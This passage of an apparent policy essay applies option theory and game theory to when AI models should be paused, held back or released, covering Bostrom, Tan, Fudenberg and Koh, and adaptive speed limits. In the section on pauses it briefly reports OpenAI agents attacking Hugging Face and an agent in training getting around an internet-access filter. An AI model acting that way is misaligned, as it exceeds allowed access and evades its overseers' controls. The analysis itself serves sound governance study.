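P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

The next table combines this threshold with the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for several starting risks.

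| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People may do best to wait a decade or more when research moves at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if research is very fast and pointless if it is very slow.

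The results change if people value distant years less. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, launching immediately is best again.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months, at 25 per cent for another year, and much more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the period of rapid progress. In many scenarios he would also speed up the work before the pause. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability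 quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

In most of Bostrom's paper, the gain from delay is only postponement value, because everyone knows in advance how fast the risk will fall. He adds learning in a separate model, in which the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent and researchers test the system as they improve it. The planner launches sooner after reassuring test results and later after worrying ones.

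In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People are better off with testing in all eight scenarios, but by at most 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and often miss a danger.

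### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected there that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that even living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world to continue.

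Bostrom replied that he was exploring the implications of one moral view and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He had taken the side of future generations in earlier papers. The paper also warns that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Habryka answered that its conclusions often leave out that qualification, and the line about surgery does read like a general conclusion.

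The best time to launch depends heavily on this choice. If the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and eventually launches superintelligence safely, ordinary deaths drop out of the formula, and the only reason not to wait is the risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research lowers the launch risk P by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when P falls to about 1 per cent, instead of 19. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the delay grows from 8 months to about 29 years. People who disagree about when to launch may therefore agree about the technology and differ only about whose lives to count.

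The rates of safety progress are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. The delays in the table range from zero to 14 years depending on that rate. The advice to hurry and then pause further assumes that safety progress speeds up once the finished system is available, and that developers stop at that point, when commercial pressure to launch would be greatest.

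People might also come to live longer without AI. One commenter on LessWrong proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, as a far safer gamble. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a later launch, but thought that few people would choose cryonics and that medical progress had been slow. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, if the death rate had fallen to 1 in 1,400 by the time the system was ready, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 per cent would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a lower discount rate.

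The best time to launch also depends on how much a successful launch would extend life. If it extended life from 40 years to only 60, and research again lowered the risk by 10 per cent a year, then under the formula the best time to launch would be when the risk reached 6 per cent instead of 19. Getting there from a starting risk of 20 per cent would take almost 11 years.

Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used the AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's basic model, failure means losing one's remaining years. Including worse outcomes would lower the acceptable risk and lengthen the delay.

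### Do pauses last?

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or push research into secret military programmes. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that progress resumes with a dangerous jump. A pause might also become a permanent ban, which corresponds to q in the release example. Bostrom suggests that people who find a launch frightening may put it off each time the date arrives, or that each new group of officials may postpone it because they are too young and healthy to feel much urgency.

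Bostrom expects the risk of a pause to depend on who imposes it. A leading developer that stops to improve safety will start again when a rival catches up. A government ban can last longer, and he worries most about an effective international ban because no country would be left to resume the work.

The pauses of 2026 fit the first part of this prediction. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release and announced in August that the pause had lasted two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

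OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. The pause has no deadline, but OpenAI decides when that condition is met and loses money until then.

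These cases suggest that q is low when a company pauses its own work. They are weak evidence about government bans, and a two-week pause may be too short to reveal much. Some government restrictions on AI have been short. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. The American order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

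Governments can also postpone rules before they take effect. Most of the duties that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposed on high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect and postponed them to December 2027. The same law moved a further set of duties to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A law that governments can postpone so late is less permanent than critics of early regulation fear. But the delay doesn't show that the duties would have been easy to repeal once companies had spent money on complying.

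Some temporary restrictions have lasted for decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s and to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force, partly because changing it takes a three-quarters majority. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. That had not happened by 2024, and the ban remained. Unlike OpenAI, the state had tied its restriction to a condition it could not meet by itself.

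Other restrictions end, but slowly. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and related viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years of review.

A few cases cannot give a reliable value for q. Long restrictions can also be justified. The international ban on ozone-destroying chemicals has lasted because the danger was real. In both the whaling and nuclear cases, ending the restriction required assembling a large majority or waiting for another government. An AI pause that many countries had to agree to end would carry the same risk, whatever its stated length.

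A hold can also fail in the opposite way, by ending before anyone has learned anything. A developer who then releases gets only 2. If this happens with probability e, holding with otherwise perfect tests is worth 8 − 6e, which is better than releasing now if e is below two-thirds. If a hold has a one in four chance of becoming permanent and a one in four chance of ending too early, it is worth 4.5, only slightly more than the 4 from releasing at once.

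## When rivals can act first

A hold can also fail if somebody else releases an equivalent model. The developer in the release example has had no rivals so far, so only it could make the irreversible choice. If others can make it too, the option to wait may disappear before the tests are finished.

### A rival in the release example

Suppose that testing will reveal the truth by the second period, and that a rival releases an equivalent model during the first period with probability r. If the rival does so, everyone gets the same benefits and harms as if the developer had released, worth 4 on average. If the rival doesn't, holding is still worth 8. Holding is therefore worth

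8(1 − r) + 4r = 8 − 4r

Releasing now is worth 4, so holding gains 4(1 − r), which shrinks as r rises but never becomes negative. A developer who cared only about the consequences for society would therefore never do worse by holding.

Most developers also gain private advantages by going first, such as customers, investment or prestige. If these are worth g, the developer holds only if 4(1 − r) is greater than g. When g is 1, r must be below three quarters. Several rivals can push r past that limit even if each is unlikely to act. If five rivals each had an independent 25 per cent chance of releasing, the chance of at least one release would be 76 per cent.

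The next table shows the largest private advantage at which holding is still better.

| Chance that a rival releases | Tests find every real harm | Tests find 75% of real harms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If the private advantage consists of customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival, society gains nothing from it. With r at 80 per cent and g at 1, the developer releases, although holding would be better for society by 0.8.

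The three-quarters limit depends on the assumption that once one model is public, the other adds neither benefit nor harm. It also depends on the rival knowing no more than the developer does today, on the rival's decision not being affected by what the developer does, and on the developer getting g only by releasing in the first period. If a developer who held back could still get g later, by releasing a safe model before the rival released anything, the limit would rise to 79 per cent.

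The conclusion can change if the rival's model is more dangerous. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, so that its release is worth −4 over the two periods. If the rival would cancel its release once the developer had gone first, the developer should release whenever r is above one third, even without a private advantage. But if the rival would release anyway, and its model would determine the outcome, going first would not prevent the harm, and the gain from holding is again 4(1 − r). A developer who argues "better us than them" therefore needs evidence that its own release would stop the rival's.

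The rival may also be watching the developer. Suppose two developers face the same choice and each gets g by releasing in the first period. Let g be 1. If its rival holds, a developer gets 8 by holding and 5 by releasing. If its rival releases, it gets 4 by holding and 5 by releasing. Each does best by copying the other, so both may hold or both may release, depending on what each expects the other to do. Economists call this a coordination game. If g is above 4, each does better by releasing whatever the other does, and only an outside change to the payoffs, such as a binding agreement, would make them hold.

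### When competition destroys the value of waiting

Dixit and Pindyck's threshold assumes that nobody else can take the project. In their standard case, a firm waits until a project is worth twice its cost. Now suppose two firms can invest in the same project, which costs 1, and the first to invest gets all of it. A firm that planned to wait until the value reached 2 would lose the project to a rival that invested at 1.9, and that rival would lose it to a firm that invested at 1.8. The undercutting stops only at a value of 1, where investing gains nothing. Competition then removes the entire value of waiting, and the firms follow the ordinary net present value rule. Pre-emption means acting early because a rival may act first.

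Weeds (2002) showed in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* that competition doesn't always have this effect. In the model, two firms can invest in competing research projects, and the first to succeed gets a patent. Neither knows whether its research will succeed, and the value of the patent changes at random. A firm that invests first gains a head start but may still lose the patent to its rival.

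Depending on the numbers, one firm may invest before the other, and competition then reduces the value of waiting. In other cases, both firms hold back because each fears that investing would start a patent race. Weeds found that these firms wait longer than they would if they cooperated. According to the 1999 version of Weeds's paper, they also wait longer than a single firm with no competitor.

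If a rival has a similar AI model ready and would publish it within days, a developer may gain little by publishing first, and both may prefer to wait. A developer with a long and secure lead also risks little by waiting. The pressure to publish first is greatest when a small lead brings a large and lasting advantage.

### Tan's race between states

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) assumes that a lead in AI does bring such an advantage. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their work on AGI when option theory predicts that states facing so much uncertainty and danger would delay.

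In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and creates something of value V if the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. The probability of alignment is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the AGI is misaligned, a catastrophe costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

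leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out. The states therefore race once V reaches

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

However large D is, it doesn't change this threshold. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, which requires V to reach

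V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose I is 1, D is 30, π is 80 per cent and the follower gets nothing. The states race once V exceeds 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 8.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 5, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 6, so each state would rather lead. If D doubles to 60, the region extends from 1.25 to 16.25. Even with D at 30, a planner who counted both states' losses would not deploy below 16.25.

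Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The worse a war would be, the less attractive striking then becomes. A state that waits in the AGI race has no such protection, because a rival's misaligned AGI would harm everyone.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose that a state with a V of 5 thinks its rival will deploy with probability r, and that it gets 0 if neither deploys. Leading is worth −3 and waiting is worth −6r, so the state should wait if r is below one half. If D doubles, leading is worth −9 and waiting −12r, so the state should wait if r is below three quarters. A larger catastrophe therefore makes waiting more attractive. D cancels out only if the state is certain that its rival will deploy.

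Tan defends that assumption by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race already under way. A 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which Tan discusses, instead describes the choice before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The results differ because the models start from different expectations about the rival, so evidence about what the rival will do matters more than the size of the catastrophe.

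Tan also shows how good intentions can speed up a race. A state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's gains a "saviour premium" of D times the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. If those probabilities are 80 and 70 per cent and D is 30, the premium is 3. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Both states may believe their own AGI would be safer, although at most one can be right.

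The result depends heavily on the follower getting almost nothing. In the example, if the follower received 46 per cent of the value, the states would not race until V reached the planner's threshold of 16.25. Tan also considers requiring the leader to post collateral of 2D before deploying, but concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin.

Tan begins with option theory but derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. They don't depend on how V may change later, and Tan doesn't price the option to wait, leaving that to future research. The model therefore shows what happens if a state thinks it can't gain by waiting, but not that the value of waiting is small compared with the pressure to go first.

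### How far two firms would push the frontier

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that it would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement is difficult. In the release example, both men describe a developer whose private advantage is below 4, since a developer with a larger advantage would release even if every other developer held.

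In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed. Either can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

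By continuing a little longer, a firm raises its profit by some percentage but risks losing everything. A firm that is level with its rival and assumes the rival is about to stop will continue until the percentage gain no longer exceeds the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this point if each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then find that pulling ahead isn't worth the risk. The frontier also goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, because competition only adds reasons to continue.

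We can calculate both limits with values from one of their examples, counting time in years. Progress expands the market at a rate of 30 per cent a year, and the firm that is ahead gets a larger share. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20 per cent a year and rises by about half each year.

| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm always gets half of the market | 1.0 | 22% |
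| Firms compete for market share: lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Firms compete for market share: ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

Competition for market share more than triples how far the firms may go, even though each can see exactly what the other is doing. The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit. If a disaster also harmed other people, society would want the firms to stop sooner.

The firms know how dangerous each level of technology is, so they learn nothing by waiting. The model is about restraint and does not involve quasi-option value. In the release example, a developer waits to find out whether to go ahead, whereas these firms stop for good because they already know the risk is too high.

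### Slow detection and low trust

Perfect monitoring is unrealistic, so Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, while the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In their numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. If detection is fast, they go past the ceiling only by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

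Low trust does more damage than slow detection. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop. Rational firms can then coordinate by both stopping on a known date, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows.

With faster detection, a side loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, which undermines a joint stop on a known date. Faster detection also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. Better detection can therefore rule out a joint stop before it makes stopping first worthwhile.

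In their numerical example, suppose that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average time to notice a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Either stop together at once or race for ever |
| Between 7 and 28 months | Always race for ever |
| Less than 7 months | May still race for ever, but the chance has an upper limit |

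The upper limit is about 90 per cent if detection takes six months, and 30 per cent even if it is immediate. This is a weak guarantee, but 8 per cent is very little trust. If each firm thought its rival was as likely to be rational as not, the limit at six months would be below 1 per cent. In this example, better detection makes stopping harder only if trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. The example is therefore a poor general argument against monitoring AI companies, although it shows that monitoring alone may not be enough when trust is very low.

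The model also assumes that a firm can't resume after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer holds if it can, because the threat to resume could prolong a race. The same threat could help the firms stop early. OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed work after pausing in 2026, so reversible stops are closer to what companies do.

They also consider a risk that continues after everyone has stopped, as it might with published weights. In that case, the firms are discouraged by the risk another step would add, not by the risk that already exists. A higher existing risk can even prolong the race, because the firms have less future value to lose.

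### Misjudging a rival

In both AI models, expectations about rivals are decisive, so the accuracy of those expectations matters. Critics say people often overstate races. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2022 essay that AI is not obviously an arms race, because someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone may gain nothing by building it first.

In some famous races, the rival was further behind than people feared. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had concluded that Germany was far from producing a weapon, but the American project continued. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs showed the following year that the United States was well ahead.

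The Soviet Union did test its own atomic bomb in 1949, so these two cases don't show that races are usually imaginary. But overestimating a rival can be the worse mistake. In the release example with g at 1, a developer who thinks r is 80 per cent when it is 30 will release and lose 1.8 compared with holding. A developer who thinks r is 30 per cent when it is 80 will hold and lose 0.2 compared with releasing. Across all values of r, overestimating it can lose up to 3, while underestimating it can lose at most 1, which is the private advantage.

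Overestimates of the chance that a rival will release can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to release, both will. The laboratory heads' statements in Davos are mild evidence that they would prefer to hold off, but did not commit them to it, since neither expected everyone else to pause. Proposals to pace AI development internationally are meant to turn such preferences into commitments.

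### How long withholding weights keeps the option alive

There is some evidence about how soon a rival will publish comparable weights. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's strongest open model. The average gap was four months, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

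Four months is therefore a rough estimate of how long a leading company can keep a capability out of open models by withholding its own weights. The release example shows how quickly tests would have to deliver. Let each period last a year, and suppose that an equivalent open model will certainly appear after M months. Withholding the weights for T months of testing loses an average of 2T/12. If the tests then reveal any real harm, keeping the weights private until the rival's model appears saves an average of 6(M − T)/12. The hold is worthwhile if

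T < 3M/4

With a gap of four months, waiting for perfect tests is worthwhile only if they finish within three months. For tests that find only half of real harms, the limit is about ten weeks. A private advantage of 1 cuts the limit for perfect tests to six weeks. These limits assume that the rival ignores what the tests find. If the developer published the results and the rival held back too, a longer wait could be worthwhile.

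Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain and depends on how one measures the gap. The gap is four months if an open model counts as having caught up once it might plausibly be as good as the closed model, and six months if the best estimate of its capability has to be higher. Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

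An average over many skills is also a poor guide to a particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months with GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in cyber at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

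With a gap of seven months, perfect tests would need to produce results within just over five months. The gap could be longer or shorter for another danger, such as help with biological weapons.

The estimate also comes from a period when several companies were publishing strong models. If they stopped, the gap would grow. The gap could also depend on what closed companies do, because other developers can train their models on a closed model's answers. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent this while the company still sells access to the model.

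Two models with the same test score aren't necessarily equally harmful, because one may be harder to run or have better safeguards. An open model could also match a closed one on average but be worse at the capability that makes the closed model dangerous.

For a company at the frontier of open models, the relevant gap is the one to the next-best open model, which may be much shorter. Z.ai was in this position when it presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It withheld the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It missed its announced date and released the weights on 28 August.

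According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI is not a fully independent observer, since it co-wrote its framework for open models with Z.ai.

Two weeks is a small part of even a short gap, so Z.ai probably risked little by waiting. It is less clear whether it waited long enough. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting security flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. In late October, when Z.ai could no longer withhold the weights, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

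## Policies that keep a choice open

Z.ai itself decided how long to withhold GLM-5.3 and when it had learned enough. A government that wants companies to keep such choices open has to write rules for firms that know more about their technology than the government does and often gain more by going ahead than by waiting.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can raise the level of a technology over a series of periods but can't lower it. The level can stand for how widely the firm deploys the technology or how far the firm has developed it.

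In this model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Information comes from increasing its use (learning by use) and from the passing of time (learning by waiting), and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for years, so neither a large rollout observed briefly nor a small one observed for years would reveal it. Earlier models of regulation allowed for only one kind of learning.

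At higher levels, society gains more if the technology is good and loses more if it is bad. If society's payoff in a period is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function and g(0) = 0. The firm may therefore capture an outsized share of the gains or suffer less than its share of the harm, which makes it more willing than society to take risks. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator.

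The regulator can tax the firm, forbid certain levels or do both. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that it first work out what it would do if it ran the technology itself and knew only what a regulator will know. That means choosing levels ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, none lower than the one before, to maximize the average of

V(μ₁, ℓ₁) + β × V(μ₂, ℓ₂) + β² × V(μ₃, ℓ₃) + …

Here V is society's expected payoff in a period, μ is the current probability that the technology is good, and β discounts later periods. The levels in this plan become the caps. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap rises as reassuring evidence arrives and stops rising after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

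In the release example, when the developer's private tests would find half of all real harms, the best plan for society was to release a third of the family of models in the first period and the rest in the second, unless somebody had discovered a harm. That plan is worth 5.33. A regulator can turn it into a speed limit by capping release at one third, then lifting the cap later unless somebody has discovered a harm. Without a cap, a developer that counts only half of the harm would release everything at once, which is worth 4 to society. Under the cap, it releases a third first, and society gets 5.33.

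Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the developer has learned and however bold it is. No rule can guarantee more than 5.33, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can improve on the regulator's own best plan. The speed limit always delivers at least 5.33, because a developer that stops short of the cap must have a reason to think that going further would be a mistake. Since the developer counts only part of the harm, society should want to stop there too.

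The guarantee is a minimum, and another rule may do better on average. Suppose the developer already knows from private tests whether the model is harmful. Under the cap, it releases nothing if the model is harmful, and if the model is safe it releases a third first and the rest later. Society gets 10.67. Without a cap, the same developer would release all of a safe model at once, and society would get 16.

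A tax has the opposite weakness. Suppose the developer pays a tax of 4 for a full release in the first period, and proportionally less for a partial release. The developer that has learned nothing and counts half of the harm would again release a third, while the one that knows the truth would release a safe model in full. But a developer that counted only a tenth of the harm would pay the tax and release everything, leaving society with 4.

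### Whether the regulator would keep the rule

A regulator may announce a rule and later prefer another because the firm has stopped early in the hope of better terms, because the regulator has seen enough to rule out some of the firms it was guarding against, or because the higher technology level has changed the regulator's own incentives. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every point, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Their second theorem is that, when the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

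For example, a regulator might combine the same cap with a payment to firms that reach it. The regulator would later do better to drop the payment, because firms would then be more willing to stop early if they got bad news.

The regulator keeps the rule only in the narrow sense of having no reason of its own to change it. A new government with different aims might change it, and so might a regulator under pressure from industry. The theorems also assume that the regulator can observe the level and enforce the cap perfectly, which is easier for the number of users of a hosted model than for a laboratory's internal progress.

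The worst-case guarantee holds whatever the firm knows or wants, but it depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the probability that the technology is good. A regulator that wrongly believes the technology is almost certainly good will set the cap too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

The most important omission is competition. The model has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it waits at the cap. If a rival outside the regulator's reach can release an equivalent AI model, the cap protects less, and a firm held to it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. A regulator could include the rival's likely release date in its plan, but the theorems don't cover how the rival would respond.

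The model can include safety work that may turn a bad technology into a good one. The chance of this does not increase as the level rises, because harms are harder to repair at large scale. The speed limit keeps both of its properties when the regulator accounts for this possibility in its plan. In Mensink and Requate's terms, the regulator then gains pure postponement value as well as quasi-option value.

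Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a lot. The version of their paper that says this is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Staged access and preset triggers

Developers have mostly used two other methods. With staged access, a developer opens a model to a chosen group before, or instead of, the public. In 2024 Anthropic planned to relax its safeguards for vetted partners, judging each partner by its trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use. With a preset trigger, a developer announces in advance what it will do if a model crosses a certain threshold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, worked this way. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*,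 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

| | Adaptive speed limit | Staged access | Preset trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the learning comes from | Time, and use up to the cap | Use by a chosen group | Tests, at the dates the rule sets |
| What stays reversible | Any increase above the cap | All access, while the developer hosts the model | Only steps beyond the threshold |
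| Main cost | Benefits lost above the cap, and a regulator able to revise it | Benefits lost by people outside the group, and vetting | Safeguards prepared in advance, and mistakes in a threshold chosen early |

Staged access is the easiest policy to reverse, as the hosted trials discussed earlier showed, but the people given early access may not be representative of later users. A trigger imposes almost no burden until a model approaches the threshold, but someone has to choose that threshold before knowing what the dangerous model will look like.

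Anthropic's experience shows how hard that is. In 2023 the company left its later levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too strict. It also began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, having found that the shorter interval led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and found it difficult to define in a way that staff could apply.

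The thresholds it did define were hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

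In the release example, the learning chance is low because the results of even an excellent study arrive after the next decision. A speed limit can fix this by lengthening the interval between models, which gives a slow study time to finish. A trigger can't, because it acts only on existing results. Giving studies time to finish is a better reason for a speed limit than any particular threshold, but it applies only if somebody is running the study.

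### Working out what one would have to believe

All three methods depend on probabilities that people can't measure well. One option is to ask how informative the tests would have to be for a hold to break even, and then whether anyone believes they are that informative.

Let B be the expected benefit of publication per period and H the expected harm, and let N be the number of periods for which the weights would be in use, counting the hold itself. A developer who holds for one period loses B − H. In each of the N − 1 later periods, the developer avoids an expected harm of L × H, where L is the learning chance. The hold breaks even when

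L = (B/H − 1) / (N − 1)

In the release example, B is 8, H is 6 and N is 2, which gives the threshold of one third. The next table shows it for other values.

| Expected benefit divided by expected harm | Weights in use for 2 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (release example) | 33% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | Never worth holding | 50% | 22% |
| 5 | Never worth holding | 100% | 44% |
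| 10 | Never worth holding | Never worth holding | 100% |

People who disagree about the probability and size of harm need only agree on the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm, and often only roughly. If the ratio is between 1.5 and 3 and the weights would be in use for ten periods, the threshold for the share of real harms that testers must find is between 6 and 22 per cent. Testers who would find half of them clear it anywhere in that range. With only two periods, the same disagreement matters, because the threshold is 50 per cent at a ratio of 1.5 and above 100 per cent at a ratio of 3. If the ratio is below 1, the developer shouldn't release on today's evidence, however good the tests are.

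Each period is as long as the hold, so a three-month hold on weights that would be in use for 30 months gives an N of 10. Rivals shorten the horizon. If an equivalent open model will appear in four months, a one-month hold gives an N of 4 and a threshold of 11 per cent in the release example, while a two-month hold gives an N of 2 and a threshold of 33 per cent.

Sometimes the plausible range for L includes the threshold. Suppose testers in the two-period example think they would find between 20 and 60 per cent of real harms. If the true figure is 20 per cent, holding loses 0.8 compared with releasing, while if it is 60 per cent, releasing loses 1.6 compared with holding. Unless there is reason to think the lower end is more likely, the developer should hold.

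The main limitation is that L covers only harms that testers know to look for. Nobody can say what share of the harms they haven't thought of a test would catch, so a calculated threshold can make a test programme seem more complete than it is.

Gan uses the same approach on a larger scale, working backwards from the promised ceiling on monthly danger and limit on delay to get the 57 per cent minimum for the productivity of safety research, mentioned earlier. Without any protection, the last model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a developer puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 more because the AI Futures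 Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. Safety research therefore has at most 30 months, and must be at least 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, as productive as the central estimate.

### What flood planners could and could not calculate

Flood-defence planners have used real options analysis, which applies the methods of Dixit and Pindyck to public projects. Their problem resembles the release example because a sea wall is expensive and permanent, and the sea may rise slowly or fast. In Dunedin, New Zealand, a once-in-a-century day of rain brings about 141 millimetres. By 2090 it could bring 148 or 172, depending on how the climate changes, and the two cases would require very different investment in the city's drains.

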